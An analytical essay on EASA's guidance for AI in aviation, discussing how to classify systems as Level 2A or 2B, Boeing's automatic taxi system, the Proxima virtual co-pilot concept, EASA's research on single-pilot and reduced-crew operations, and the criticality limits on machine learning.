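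An applicant that reports only how many pilot errors its system catches leaves out the errors the system causes. EASA does not consider it feasible to set a limit on error frequency in trials with flight crews, so a comparison would be more useful than a pass mark. Crews could fly the same scenarios with and without the system, including some in which it fails, and the applicant could count the serious errors that were not corrected in time.

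## Deciding whether a system is 2A or 2B

A system's level partly determines how much evidence on errors and failures the applicant has to produce. The applicant proposes the level itself under Objective CL-01, justifies it, and discusses it with the regulator.

### The steps before classification

The applicant first describes who will use the system and for what. Under CO-01, the applicant lists the end users and states the form of teaming for each: cooperation, collaboration or none. For example, a system that plans descents with the pilot and sends the plan to the airline's dispatcher might collaborate with the pilot but not team with the dispatcher.

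One of the main differences between cooperation and collaboration is how tasks are divided, and at this stage the applicant has not yet divided them. The applicant should therefore treat its entry under CO-01 as a first guess and correct it later if necessary.

Under CO-02, the applicant lists each end user's goals and high-level tasks. Under CO-03, the applicant decides what the system includes, and EASA lets each domain use its own definition of "system". On an aircraft, a system is a set of related items that perform a specific function. In air traffic control, a "functional system" also includes people and procedures.

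The concept of operations under CO-04 is the most useful document for classifying a system because it contains operational scenarios. Each scenario starts with a triggering event, such as a controller changing the runway, and sets out the actions that follow. A good scenario shows who decides at each step and whether anyone else has to approve. EASA wants scenarios for both normal and degraded operation.

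Under CO-05, the applicant should also involve end-user representatives. This lets pilots object if the concept of operations claims, for example, that the crew will check every decision during a busy approach.

### The rules for choosing a level

EASA gives five rules for the classification itself:

- Classify only the system that contains machine learning. Tasks that people perform alone, or that conventional subsystems perform, do not count.
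- Classify by high-level task, without slicing the system into small functions.
- If several levels apply, take the highest one the system meets, considering its full capability.
- Keep the level fixed, even if the amount of automation varies in operation.
- In case of doubt, assume the higher level.

The rule against slicing prevents some absurd results. For example, a camera system that removes noise from its images does so unsupervised. Classified alone, this function would look like Level 3B, although the pilot has no reason to oversee it.

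Under the highest-level rule, a system that predicts climb rates (1A), suggests radio frequencies (1B) and configures the aircraft for landing (2A) is classified as 2A. Adding one collaborative function would make the whole system 2B.

EASA gives a system one fixed level, whereas on most scales of automation a system can move up and down during a flight. A system that collaborates in cruise but only gives advice on approach is a 2B system throughout. Because EASA classifies a system by its full capability, a collaborative function may count even if an airline has switched it off. EASA has an objective for deactivating unused functions of off-the-shelf models, but does not link it to the classification. A developer that wants to start at 2A would be safer leaving the collaborative function out of the version it submits.

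The rule against slicing and the highest-level rule can conflict. An applicant that defines its tasks too narrowly may end up with a level that is too high, but defining them too broadly can leave a collaborative function unnoticed inside a task that is otherwise 2A. EASA's definition of a high-level task still leaves the applicant a good deal of choice.

### Boeing's automatic taxi system

One of the use cases in Issue 02 shows how much that choice matters. Boeing is researching an experimental system that taxis an airliner between the gate and the runway, and is working on it with EASA under an innovation partnership contract. It would work roughly as follows:

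1. The ground controller gives a taxi clearance by radio.
2. The system checks that the clearance is for its own aircraft and reads it back, asking for clarification if necessary.
3. The system plans a route from the clearance, once the crew has confirmed it, and displays the route.
4. The crew checks the route and activates the system.
5. The system operates the thrust, steering and brakes. It detects obstacles with a laser scanner and stops, follows them or goes around them.
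6. If the controller changes the clearance, the system reads back the change and adjusts the route if necessary.

The aircraft still has two pilots. The one who would normally taxi the aircraft monitors the system instead, and can override or disconnect it at any time.

The use case classifies the system as Level 2A. The system controls the aircraft rather than only advising the crew, so it cannot be Level 1. It is 2A rather than 2B because it performs a predefined task that serves the crew's goal of reaching a particular place, and the crew and the system do not reallocate tasks along the way.

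The readback makes the system hard to classify, because the system transmits it without waiting for a pilot's approval. According to the use case, this gives the system some authority and leaves the crew with only partial authority, which is a mark of Level 2B. The use case still classifies the system as 2A, on the principle that a system belongs at the level "it most closely aligns with". One or a few features of a higher level should not be enough to move it up.

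The text refers to EASA's guidance as an outsider would, calling it "the Concept Paper", so Boeing's team probably drafted this argument, which EASA published without comment.

### Whether the readback makes it Level 2B

The closest-match principle is hard to reconcile with EASA's rules, under which the applicant takes the highest level the system meets and assumes the higher level if in doubt.

The principle would also be a bad general rule. Suppose a system has nine cooperative tasks and one collaborative task, in which it negotiates a new route with the pilot and changes how the two of them divide the flying. Its closest match would be 2A because nine of its ten tasks are cooperative, but the collaborative task is the one that most needs the 2B objectives.

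The readback may affect the level, although Boeing could argue that it is too small a slice of the taxiing task to do so. EASA's warning against slicing concerns functions that the end user is not supposed to oversee, and the crew is supposed to monitor the exchange with the controller. EASA's virtual co-pilot example also treats communication as a high-level task of its own.

The use case leaves the point unsettled because, under CO-02, it lists the crew's tasks as activating, monitoring and overriding the system, which would fit almost any automatic equipment. It would be more useful to list them as agreeing a clearance with the controller, choosing a route and moving the aircraft along it. The radio exchange would then clearly be a task with its own division of authority.

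A better argument for 2A comes from EASA's notes on the boundaries, which describe a 2B system as able to take over some authority, share situation awareness and readjust the division of tasks in real time. If 2B requires all three abilities, the taxi system does not qualify, because its division of tasks is fixed. The highest level it meets is then 2A, and no closest-match principle is needed.

This argument depends almost entirely on the third ability. The system may well have the second, since the use case requires it to explain its intent, goals and constraints to the pilot in real time. The argument also has a weakness, because the table of levels that CL-01 refers to separates 2A from 2B by the kind of human control and the end user's authority, and doesn't mention the division of tasks.

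EASA places the automatic landing at Level 2A, which also supports 2A here, because it would be strange to rank a radio readback above a decision to land. The taxi system also chooses by itself whether to stop for an obstacle or go around it, and the use case doesn't treat this as a loss of human authority.

The use case also mentions that the crew can correct the exchange with the controller, so the crew lacks only the chance to approve the readback beforehand. If the crew really could not intervene in the readback, the system would not qualify for Level 2.

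| Way of deciding | Level of the taxi system |
|---|---|
| Closest match | 2A |
| Highest level met, if partial authority is enough for 2B | 2B |
| Highest level met, if 2B needs all three abilities | 2A |
| Comparison with the automatic landing | 2A |
| Higher level in case of doubt | 2B |

Level 2A is the more sensible classification, but it is less certain than the use case suggests. An applicant that wants to rely on 2A would do better to argue that 2B requires all three abilities, and to ask EASA early to confirm this reading. It should not treat the use case as a precedent, because EASA writes directly after it that there is "no compelling example" of a Level 2 system, beyond research, that could serve as a reference.

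### Removing the doubt

The readback deserves a pilot's attention at both 2A and 2B, because a system that reads back a clearance without objecting has in effect accepted it. For example, a crew that has not finished its checklists might have asked to wait before crossing a runway, but after the system's readback the controller expects the aircraft to cross.

The system may also mishear the clearance. Suppose it mishears one clearance in 100, and the controller misses one in ten of the wrong readbacks. One clearance in 1,000 then goes wrong without the controller noticing, and only the crew can catch it.

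The crew has a good chance to do so before the aircraft first moves, because it has to confirm the clearance and check the route. The protection is less certain once the aircraft is moving. Boeing's list of responsibilities requires the system to ask for approval of a route before following it, but the example scenario does not mention a new approval when the controller changes the clearance. An applicant should state what the aircraft does while the new route awaits approval. For example, it could continue along the part of the old route that is still valid and stop before the new route diverges.

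The simplest solution for the readback is to have the crew confirm the clearance before the system transmits. The crew already has to confirm it, so only the order of the steps would change. This would add a few seconds on a busy frequency, but it would remove the one feature that, according to the use case itself, is a mark of 2B.

A confirmation helps only if the pilot checks what they are confirming. Pilots in Olson and Sarter's experiment often approved automated actions without noticing a conflict. A pilot who presses "confirm" 20 times a day may also stop reading the text. The system should show the clearance in a form the pilot can compare with what the controller said, with runway crossings and stopping points highlighted.

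### What depends on the level

The level partly determines which objectives apply. EASA sorts them into four groups: those that apply from 1A upwards, from 1B upwards, from 2A upwards, and only at 2B. EASA's guidance on collaboration, HF-01 to HF-09, is the main addition at 2B.

Some of these objectives would fit the taxi system badly. HF-09, for example, would require Boeing to deal with a changing division of tasks, which the system does not have. HF-04 fits much better because it covers decisions that need a cross-check under existing procedures. It might be best to classify the system as 2A and apply HF-04 anyway. EASA doesn't describe such a combination, but the classification rules don't prevent an applicant from meeting an objective voluntarily.

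EASA notes that even a 1A system could be safety-critical, because the assurance level is largely independent of the AI level. The assurance level determines whether the applicant has to satisfy an objective, has to satisfy it with independence (broadly, with someone other than the developer checking the work), or may decide for itself whether to satisfy it. Moving a system from 2B to 2A therefore removes some objectives but doesn't relax the remaining ones.

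Two systems at the same level can also need different amounts of scrutiny. For example, EASA classifies a radio aid as Level 1B whether the pilot tunes the suggested frequency by hand or accepts it and lets the equipment tune the radio, but EASA expects to assess the two versions differently.

The level also affects which rules have to change. EASA expects new certification guidance for 2B but not for 2A. It also expects to revise the air operations rules on crews and how they share tasks. A 2B applicant may depend on both changes, because an airline can't benefit from a certified system if the operating rules don't allow its crews to use it as intended.

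This advantage of 2A may not last. The terms of reference for EASA's rulemaking task include "all related Certification Specifications" among the documents to amend. That list covers AI in general, so it does not show that EASA has changed its mind about 2A. But applicants should not assume that the specifications will stay the same until their systems are ready.

Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the Spanish flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no Level 2 approvals before 2035. If he is right, classifying a product as 2A rather than 2B will not bring it to market much sooner. However, EASA included Level 2 in its first draft specifications, which suggests that it expects some approvals earlier.

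### The incentive to claim 2A

An applicant with a borderline system has good reasons to prefer 2A. At 2A, the applicant has fewer objectives to meet and less need to wait for new rules. Choosing 2A also avoids a dispute with pilots. The pilots' associations ECA & IFALPA (2025) demand full human control, which is easier to reconcile with the end user's full authority at 2A than with the partial authority at 2B.

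The incentive to avoid a 2B label is strongest for products like the taxi system, which assist a normal crew and whose makers gain little from the label. A company that wants its system to replace part of a second pilot's work has less reason to avoid it, because collaboration is the system's main selling point.

An applicant could lower its level without making the system any safer. It could:

- define a high-level task so broadly that a collaborative function disappears inside it;
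- present one product as two systems, so that the 2B objectives apply only to the smaller one;
- describe a large number of task divisions as predefined, although the crew and the system choose between them in flight;
- add a confirmation button that gives the crew full authority on paper but that a busy pilot will press without thinking.

Splitting the product is sometimes legitimate. Boeing could reasonably classify the taxi system's radio and steering functions separately if the radio function could work without the steering function and a failure of one did not affect the other. But the steering follows a route based on the radio function's output, so classifying them separately would hide the most important connection between them.

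The regulator can test a 2A claim by going through the scenarios in the concept of operations and asking what the crew knows before each decision takes effect. It can then compare the answers with what crews do in a simulator. If the applicant says that pilots check every route, but pilots in the simulator approve most routes within a second, the 2A claim is weak.

EASA could also weaken the incentive by offering another route to relief. In Issue 02, EASA rules out any reduction of the assurance level for items in the machine-learning part of a system. According to mefby, Proposed Issue 03 would allow a reduction of one level if the system demonstrably makes operations safer overall. An EASA board would judge each case, and the reduction would not be available for the most catastrophic failures. The taxi system might be a candidate, since Boeing expects it to make crews more aware of their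 surroundings and their clearances from the controller. An applicant could then seek relief by proving a safety benefit, which would be better than arguing over whether the system is 2A or 2B.

### How the newer drafts treat the boundary

NPA 2025-07 includes classification in its proposed specifications. EASA told Halldale that the draft classifies systems by their level of authority and also uses their effect on safety to adjust the assurance requirements.

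mefby gives a similar account of Proposed Issue 03, in which three questions separate the levels: whether a person is directly in the loop, who makes the decision, and how much authority the AI has. A 2A and a 2B system would usually get the same answer to the first two questions, since both have a person in the loop and both can decide automatically. The third question would then have to separate them.

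Both accounts are short summaries, and the draft's definitions of cooperation and collaboration seem almost unchanged. But if authority has become the deciding criterion, the case for putting the taxi system at 2A is weaker, because its fixed division of tasks would no longer keep it out of 2B. The classification would depend on whether an unapproved readback counts as authority. Changing the order of the steps could then affect the system's level as well as being convenient for Boeing.

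Emphasizing authority also makes the split more contentious. The European Cockpit Association warned in Halldale against giving AI even limited operational authority, which is an objection to Level 2B itself. Moving the boundary would not address that objection, and might encourage applicants to describe collaborative systems as cooperative, leaving pilots with the same system and fewer safeguards.

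Other commenters in the article pay less attention to the split. The regulatory affairs team at CAE, a flight-training company, lists the draft's main considerations as level of automation, degree of human oversight and risk assessment. Mitchell calls all of Level 2 "human-AI collaboration" before he separates 2A from 2B, which suggests the terms are easy to confuse even for people who follow the subject. Without EASA's responses to the consultation, it is unclear how many comments asked for a different boundary.

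The split between 2A and 2B may also matter less outside Europe. The list of levels that EASA presented in Kuala Lumpur does not separate them. EASA offered its approach as a reference that others need not copy, and recommended early, non-binding technical discussions to avoid late surprises. An authority that adopted only the broad levels would have no reason to decide whether the taxi system is 2A or 2B, but it would still have to decide whether the crew should approve the readback.

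### An independent view of certification

Independent research gives some reasons to consider more than a system's 2A or 2B label. *Challenges and new Directions for the Certification of AI and Advanced Automation* (Lanzi, Spiller and colleagues, 2024) reviews EASA's approach alongside other methods for HUCAN, a European research project developing a way to certify highly automated air traffic systems. The paper argues that an AI system's safety depends on how the system interacts with people, procedures and other equipment, and so is not built into the system.

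Lanzi and colleagues also criticise ARP4761, the usual safety assessment standard for aircraft systems. Its techniques, such as fault trees, work well for components that break, but they consider these techniques unsuitable for analysing human performance and procedures. A fault tree could include a failed laser scanner in the taxi system, but it would be much less useful if every component worked and the crew, the controller and the system were each working from a different route.

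Boeing used System-Theoretic Process Analysis, which is better suited to this problem. It models an operation as a set of human and automatic controllers that send each other commands and feedback. The model of the taxi system lists the responsibilities of the ground controller, the pilots, the automation and other traffic.

Such a model is also a good basis for classification, because it shows which commands take effect without anyone's approval. In Boeing's list, the automation provides the readback and avoids obstacles, while the pilot approves the route. An applicant could give the same model to several assessors who do not know which level the applicant wants. If they split evenly between 2A and 2B, the classification is in doubt, and under EASA's rule the system should be 2B until the applicant changes the design or EASA clarifies the boundary.

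## Virtual co-pilots and single-pilot flight

EASA had no convincing real example of a Level 2 system, so the AI task force of its Scientific Committee invented Proxima, a virtual co-pilot that would let one pilot fly a large airliner. In Issue 02, EASA presents Proxima as a first description of what Level 2B systems could do at their full potential, with teamwork comparable to that of today's two-pilot crews.

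Proxima's main end user is the captain, who keeps much the same role as today but hands some decisions to the system. Controllers are also end users because they would talk to Proxima on the radio. EASA gives Proxima four jobs: configuring the aircraft for landing, programming the flight computer, communicating, and identifying and managing failures. Proxima would also monitor the pilot for overload or incapacitation and adjust its help to match.

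### An approach to Frankfurt

EASA's scenario starts with a single-pilot flight from Paris to Frankfurt descending through 10,000 feet. During the approach, the automatic flight control system fails and the autopilot disconnects. The pilot decides to carry on and land by hand. On a normal three-degree path, the aircraft covers about 30 nautical miles between 10,000 feet and the runway, which takes nine minutes at an average of 200 knots.

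Flying an approach by hand is a basic skill, but it leaves the pilot little attention for anything else, so Proxima takes on the rest. EASA doesn't script the exchange. It only mentions that Proxima could interpret information, start a conversation, operate aircraft systems and talk to the controller. One plausible version is:

| Event | What Proxima might do | Feature of collaboration | What EASA leaves open |
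|---|---|---|---|
| The autopilot disconnects | Offer to take the radio and the navigation | Redividing tasks in real time | Who had these tasks before, and who starts the change |
| The pilot decides to continue | Suggest a few minutes in a holding pattern to deal with the failure | Negotiation towards a shared goal | What the "common set of goals" contains |
| The controller changes the runway | Read back the instruction, reprogram the flight computer and tell the pilot | Sharing situation awareness | Whether the pilot confirms the change first |
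| The aircraft slows down | Extend the flaps and undercarriage | None, since a 2A assistant could do this | Whether the pilot gets a warning first |
| The aircraft sinks below the approach path | Call out the deviation | Sharing situation awareness | What happens if the pilot does not respond |

The warning about the flaps matters because extending them changes the forces on the controls. In a two-pilot crew, the pilot flying asks for the flaps, and the pilot monitoring checks the speed before moving the lever. If Proxima extends them without being asked, the pilot loses both the choice of when to extend them and the speed check.

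One of Proxima's most useful abilities is comparing its own information with what the displays show the pilot, which doesn't require guessing what the pilot believes. In the Paris altimeter incident, for example, it could have detected that the altimeter setting differed from the airport's broadcast.

EASA seems to have written the use case in a hurry. After the autopilot is lost, Proxima monitors "the still functioning AP" (autopilot). If one autopilot still worked, the pilot would probably switch it on instead of flying by hand. The expected benefits include help confirming a radio frequency when the audio is poor, which fits EASA's radio aid much better than a virtual co-pilot.

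EASA also gives little justification for classifying Proxima as Level 2B. EASA lists common goals, shared tasks, natural language, decisions that the pilot can override, some authority, shared situation awareness and the ability to adjust strategies and task allocation. Natural language and an override don't separate 2B from 2A. The other items do, but EASA asserts them without showing them in use. An applicant could write the same list about almost any product, so Proxima illustrates the definition but doesn't test it.

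### Watching the pilot

EASA's list of possible interfaces includes cameras that track the pilot's pupils, blinking and facial expression, and sensors that measure grip strength, sweat, and heart and brain activity. Proxima would use them to estimate the pilot's workload and fatigue.

At EASA's AI Days in 2024, Antoine-Alexandre André of the European Commission listed emotion recognition in the workplace among the practices the AI Act prohibits, except for medical or safety reasons. Under the Act's recitals, detecting fatigue in professional pilots to prevent accidents does not count as emotion recognition, so a drowsiness monitor should fall outside the ban. But EASA's list of inputs also includes "emotions", and an applicant would have to rely on the safety exception to use them.

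Pilots may object to such monitoring even if the law allows it. The European Cockpit Association told Halldale that operators must not use pilots' data to punish them or for commercial gain, and that any use requires the pilots' collective consent. An airline that kept recordings of a pilot's heart rate could use them to question the pilot's fitness to fly. Designers could avoid much of this dispute by processing the measurements on board and deleting them after the flight, although accident investigators would want to keep some.

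### When the pilot can no longer override

If a captain collapses today, the first officer takes over and lands. Proxima can detect incapacitation, but EASA doesn't explain what it does next.

Level 2 requires that a human be able to oversee and override the system, but nobody on board could do so if Proxima landed the aircraft. Proxima would then be working at Level 3, and because EASA classifies a system by its full capability, the whole product would be Level 3. Landing would be even harder in the Frankfurt scenario because the autopilot that Proxima would presumably need has failed, whereas a human first officer could land by hand.

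A designer could keep the virtual co-pilot at Level 2B by leaving the emergency landing to a separate, conventional system. Garmin's Autoland, which the FAA first certified in 2020 on a small turboprop, already chooses an airport and lands there if the pilot cannot. But such a system also needs working automatic flight controls, so it would not help in the Frankfurt case unless it had its own set.

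The "1% rule" from aviation medicine gives a rough idea of how reliable the replacement would have to be. It allows a pilot to fly in a two-pilot crew if their risk of sudden incapacitation is at most 1% a year, or about one in a million per hour. It assumes that incapacitation is immediately dangerous only during a tenth of the flight, mostly near the ground, and that the other pilot fails to recover in one out of 100 such cases. The risk of an accident is then 10^-6 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 10^-9, or one in a billion per hour.

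With only one pilot, incapacitation in cruise is dangerous too, because somebody or something still has to land the aircraft. To reach the same figure of 10^-9, the system would have to land safely in 999 out of 1,000 cases of incapacitation, whenever they happened during the flight.

### Cockpit assistants in development

Real projects are much more modest than Proxima. The SafeTeam project developed an assistant that predicts unstable approaches, such as when an aircraft is too fast or too high to land safely. The SafeTeam Consortium's *Digital Assistant Implementation and Regulatory Considerations* (2025) describes a model trained on flight data from airlines including Iberia and Pegasus, and limited to the Airbus A320 family. The model uses data recorded between ten and four miles before the runway. If it predicts an unstable approach, the assistant shows the pilots a text message but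 doesn't suggest what to do.

The test platform is a research simulator at the Technical University of Munich. Regulators from the UK's Civil Aviation Authority tried the assistant there and found it promising but still in its "discovery phase". The model did not fully account for differences in weight, weather and airport elevation, which all affect the right approach speed. The regulators thought it was too early to take a formal position.

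Pilots in focus groups were sceptical, saying they usually recognise an unstable approach and know how to correct it. This is probably true, but it doesn't settle whether an assistant would help. The Flight Safety Foundation has found that crews continue about 97% of unstable approaches to a landing, although airlines generally require them to go around. If crews mostly know that the approach is unstable and continue anyway, they need a challenge to their decision more than another alert. That would be a role for a Level 2B system. SafeTeam's assistant is Level 1A because it only analyses information. It would be Level 1B if it also suggested corrections, such as using the airbrakes.

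*Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) describes a simpler product that has got further with a regulator, an aid from the avionics company Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude. It uses a small neural network in place of an algorithm that needed much more computing power. Collins chose this function because it carries little risk, since the pilot decides whether to follow the recommendation. The FAA and Collins agreed on how to show that the network meets existing requirements, and recorded this in an approved issue paper, the FAA's counterpart to EASA's Certification Review Item. The aid would be Level 1B on EASA's scale.

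HAIKU, a European research project, worked on two cockpit assistants. One directs a startled pilot's attention to the relevant instruments, and the other helps a crew choose a diversion airport. The second assistant would use some of the abilities EASA wants for collaboration if it discussed the choice with the crew, but it is Level 1B as long as the crew makes the decision and carries it out.

DragonFly is a set of functions that Airbus began testing on an A350 in about 2022. In an emergency, the aircraft can select an airport, divert and land automatically. With an alert crew supervising, this resembles the automatic landing that EASA places at Level 2A. If the crew is unconscious, it would be Level 3, provided the system contains AI at all.

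| System | What it does | Who decides | Likely level |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeTeam's approach assistant | Predicts an unstable approach | Pilot | 1A |
| Collins's altitude aid | Recommends a cruising altitude | Pilot | 1B |
| FOR-DEC AI | Organises information and compares options | Pilot | 1B |
| HAIKU's diversion assistant | Helps to choose an airport | Pilot | 1B |
| DragonFly's emergency diversion | Chooses an airport, flies there and lands | System | 2A with an alert crew, otherwise 3 |

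These systems either advise a pilot who is in charge or take over from one who can't fly. None of them shares the work with a pilot who can still fly, as a Level 2B system would.

The most likely candidates for Level 2B are two projects that EASA discussed at an event in 2025. Honeywell presented DARWIN ("Digital Assistants for Reducing Workload & Collaboration"), and Collins presented JARVIS, which includes an airborne assistant. DARWIN's stated purpose is to allow single-pilot flight without raising the pilot's workload above that of a full crew.

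Measuring workload is sensible, but a reduction would not show that DARWIN is Level 2B. A system that always handled the radio would also reduce workload, even though its division of tasks would be fixed. To support a claim of Level 2B, the developers would need trials in which the plan fails and the pilot and assistant have to agree on a new one.

Language models can already discuss a plan, so they could supply part of what is missing. But Proxima's four tasks include failure management, and even the best model in the benchmark by Yuan and colleagues often mishandled light-aircraft emergencies.

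### EASA's research on smaller crews

EASA has also studied whether airlines could fly with fewer pilots, largely without reference to AI levels. The study covered two concepts. In extended minimum-crew operations, two pilots are on board for take-off and landing, but one rests during the cruise while the other flies alone. In single-pilot operations, one pilot flies alone for the whole flight.

The Dutch and German aerospace centres, NLR and DLR, did much of the work. It was one of six research actions with a combined budget of €14.2 million, and EASA wanted measures that would keep safety at least equal to that of current crews. The researchers combined several methods:

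- Risk assessment was the core of the project. Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final report on risk assessments for eMCOs and SiPOs*, brought the results together.
- Simulator experiments compared conditions with and without failures, as Niedermeier and Buch (2025), in *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies*, reported.
- A separate study, EASA's *Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of Sleep Inertia” and Task 6*, dealt with grogginess after waking, fatigue and boredom.
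- For flights with a single pilot throughout, the researchers made only a preliminary list of risks, which Roelen and van Droogenbroeck (2025), in *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs*, set out.

The final report, published in June 2025, concluded that a level of safety equivalent to that of normal crews "can currently not be demonstrated" for extended minimum-crew operations, according to African Pilot's *Single pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now*. These operations were the easier of the two concepts because they keep both pilots for the busiest phases.

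AFM's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* (2025) lists incapacitation, fatigue, drowsiness and the lack of cross-checking as the main risks that today's cockpits could not adequately reduce.

Fatigue can incapacitate a pilot. A pilot who is alone for hours in a quiet cockpit may doze off with nobody there to notice. The resting pilot can take over, but not quickly. If that pilot needs 15 minutes after waking to think clearly, an aircraft flying at 480 knots will have covered 120 nautical miles by then. In a sudden loss of cabin pressure, the pilot at the controls has well under a minute to put on an oxygen mask, so a sleeping colleague cannot help in time.

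Technology could replace some of the cross-checking more easily. When a controller sends a new altitude by data link, simple software without AI can compare it with the altitude the pilot has selected. A second pilot also judges whether the other pilot's plan makes sense, which is much harder for software to do.

The result is less final than AFM's headline suggests. AIN's *EASA Pauses Research into Single-pilot Flight Operations* (2025) notes that the researchers took the current cockpit design as their reference. They found that nobody can show this design to be safe enough with one pilot in cruise. They did not test a Level 2B system, so their conclusion is not evidence that a virtual co-pilot would fail, though it does put the burden of proof on whoever builds one.

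### What the cockpit would need

AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops* reports that, before it reconsiders the rules, EASA wants flight decks to have systems that manage workload, monitor the pilot's health, recognise security threats and provide autonomous safety backups.

Proxima covers the first two. It offers no clear protection against security threats, and a Level 2 system may not be able to provide any. In 2015, a Germanwings first officer locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew the aircraft into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board. A virtual co-pilot that the pilot can always override couldn't stop a pilot who wants to crash. If it could refuse the override, it would break EASA's condition for Level 2. Removing the second pilot therefore creates a problem that better collaboration can't solve.

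The autonomous backups go beyond Level 2 for the same reason as the emergency landing. EASA's conditions for smaller crews thus call for a combination of levels, with collaborative AI for normal flight and something closer to Level 3 for when the pilot can't or shouldn't be in control.

Europe's air operations rules still require airline jets to carry two pilots. The certification specifications for large aeroplanes separately require the manufacturer to show that the minimum crew can manage the workload. Even if a manufacturer showed that one pilot could do so, airlines would have to carry two until the operations rules changed.

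Some business jets already fly with one pilot, but regulators can withdraw that permission. *FAA Pulls Citation Single-Pilot Authorization* (Godlewski, 2026) reports that the FAA ended its single-pilot authorization for certain Cessna Citation jets in September 2026, citing safety concerns and widespread noncompliance with the previous rules. Any approval of a virtual co-pilot is likely to come with conditions too, for example on training and on which failures require the pilot to land early, and the Citation case suggests that operators may not follow them.

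### What manufacturers and pilots want

The commercial attraction is clearest on long flights, where airlines carry three or four pilots so that some can sleep. With extended minimum-crew operations, two might be enough. Reuters reported in 2021 that Airbus and Cathay Pacific were working on this for the A350. EASA gives industry needs as one reason for its research, alongside possible gains in safety and efficiency. According to AFM's *European regulator halts single pilot certification efforts amid safety and technology concerns*, Airbus would probably continue its own research after EASA paused its work on new rules.

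Supporters of smaller crews can point out that airliners used to carry a radio operator, a navigator and a flight engineer, and that flying became safer over the decades in which equipment replaced all three. Pilots' unions resisted the loss of the flight engineer, but in 1981 a US presidential task force found that new jets such as the Boeing 757 and 767 did not need a third crew member for safety.

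Each earlier crew reduction still left two people in the cockpit who could fly the aircraft and check each other. Going from two to one removes the last human backup, so a good record for those reductions is weak evidence that this one would be safe.

Unions have organised against single-pilot flight. In *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight*, the International Transport Workers' Federation announced that it was joining the "Safety Starts with 2" campaign, bringing cabin crew, ground staff, engineers and controllers into the dispute. According to FLYER, the European Cockpit Association took EASA's report as a sign that progress towards single-pilot airliners had halted, at least for now.

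Airlines would save on salaries, and AVweb mentions job security among the unions' concerns, but these financial interests don't make either side's arguments wrong. EASA's research supports the unions' position on today's cockpits. There is little evidence either way about future cockpits, because nobody has demonstrated a system that does what Proxima is supposed to do.

The European Cockpit Association does accept that AI can support analysis and improve efficiency, as long as people make the decisions. Unions would accept a virtual co-pilot much more easily if it helped two pilots without replacing either, but they would still oppose the authority that a 2B system has by definition.

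### The criticality limit

Even if the crew rules changed, EASA's limit on criticality would still be an obstacle for Proxima. The limit initially keeps machine learning out of assurance grades A and B. Grade A is for catastrophic failures, typically with the loss of the aircraft. Grade B is for hazardous failures, which could seriously injure or kill a few people or leave the crew barely able to cope. Grade C is for major failures, which could, for example, significantly increase workload, and grade D is for minor ones.

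EASA gives two reasons for the limit. There is little operational experience with its guidance, and the agency has no accepted means of compliance for some of the hardest objectives at the highest grades. For example, it is hard to put a reliable bound on how badly a model will perform on data it has never seen. Testing a model on a million images gives good evidence about how it handles similar images, but an accident may start with an image unlike them.

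The limit applies to individual items of hardware or software, not to the whole aircraft system. A virtual co-pilot could therefore contain grade A software, such as a conventional program that checks a language model's commands, as long as that software used no machine learning.

It is less clear whether this would bring the language model under the limit. Aircraft designers can often lower the assurance level of an item by adding an independent safeguard, but EASA says applicants should not do this for items inside the machine-learning part. Bezzecchi and colleagues take this to mean that applicants can't give the machine-learning element a lower criticality just because it belongs to a larger system. On that reading, a safeguard would make the aircraft safer but wouldn't make the model easier to approve.

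EASA's wording also allows a milder reading, in which a safeguard outside the machine-learning part could lower the grade of that part as a whole. Which reading applies could determine whether a virtual co-pilot can use machine learning for anything beyond advice, so a developer should ask EASA before settling on a design.

### What a virtual co-pilot could do within the limit

The grade depends on the consequences of a failure, and those depend on who else is in the cockpit. The same software can therefore be acceptable with two pilots and too critical with one:

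| Software error | With two pilots | With one pilot |
|---|---|---|
| It fails to notice that a pilot has fallen asleep | The other pilot probably notices | Nobody is watching the aircraft |
| It misses a radio call | The other pilot probably hears it | The controller has to repeat the call, possibly too late |
| It reports that a checklist item is done when it isn't | The other pilot can look at the switch | A busy pilot has to find time to look |

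A virtual co-pilot is most useful as a replacement when the pilot is asleep, overloaded or wrong, but its own failure could be catastrophic in those situations. The functions that would justify removing the second pilot are therefore the ones most likely to fall under grades A and B, which is a serious problem for single-pilot flight. Proxima, as EASA describes it, would probably not qualify for approval under the document in which it appears. EASA partly acknowledges this in Issue 02, where it notes that current AI may not be able to meet some of the objectives it sets.

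With two pilots on board, a developer has more room. A virtual co-pilot could probably:

- recommend altitudes and routes;
- read checklists aloud and keep track of open items;
- compare the fuel on board with the plan;
- suggest radio frequencies;
- warn one pilot that the other seems drowsy.

A system could collaborate on these tasks in EASA's sense, for example by taking over the fuel checks when the crew is busy, sharing what it finds and proposing a diversion. Level 2B requires a shared goal and a changing division of work, but the tasks need not be dangerous. The first 2B system may therefore be an assistant with minor duties in a two-pilot cockpit, very different from Proxima.

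The first systems approved are likely to be simpler still. According to Dubois in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, they might warn of a runway overrun, with systems that detect other aircraft to follow. Both kinds alert the pilot to a danger and leave the response to the pilot.

### Whether the newer drafts relax the limit

EASA has kept a limit in NPA 2025-07. It told Halldale that the draft deliberately sets boundaries, for example by "initially limiting the criticality level of AI systems". The blog 120magl suggests that the draft excludes only systems whose failure could be catastrophic. If so, grade B would now be open to machine learning, which would be a considerable relaxation. But the blog may have shortened the rule, so developers would need to check the draft before planning around this reading.

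Proposed Issue 03 may offer another way to meet the limit. According to mefby, it allows a one-grade reduction for systems that make operations safer overall, though not below a set minimum. A function at grade B could perhaps move to C, but whether this would bring it within the limit depends on whether EASA applies the limit before or after the reduction.

This reduction would be more plausible for a virtual co-pilot in a two-pilot cockpit than in a single-pilot one. A system that catches errors two pilots miss adds to safety, but one that replaces a pilot must first make up for everything that pilot did.

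mefby also describes "shadow operations", in which a system runs on real flights to gather data. A virtual co-pilot could do this beside a normal crew, without controlling anything. The developer could then compare its warnings with those of the pilot monitoring and count the errors that each caught. This would provide the figure that is missing for any claim that a system can replace the second person's cross-check.

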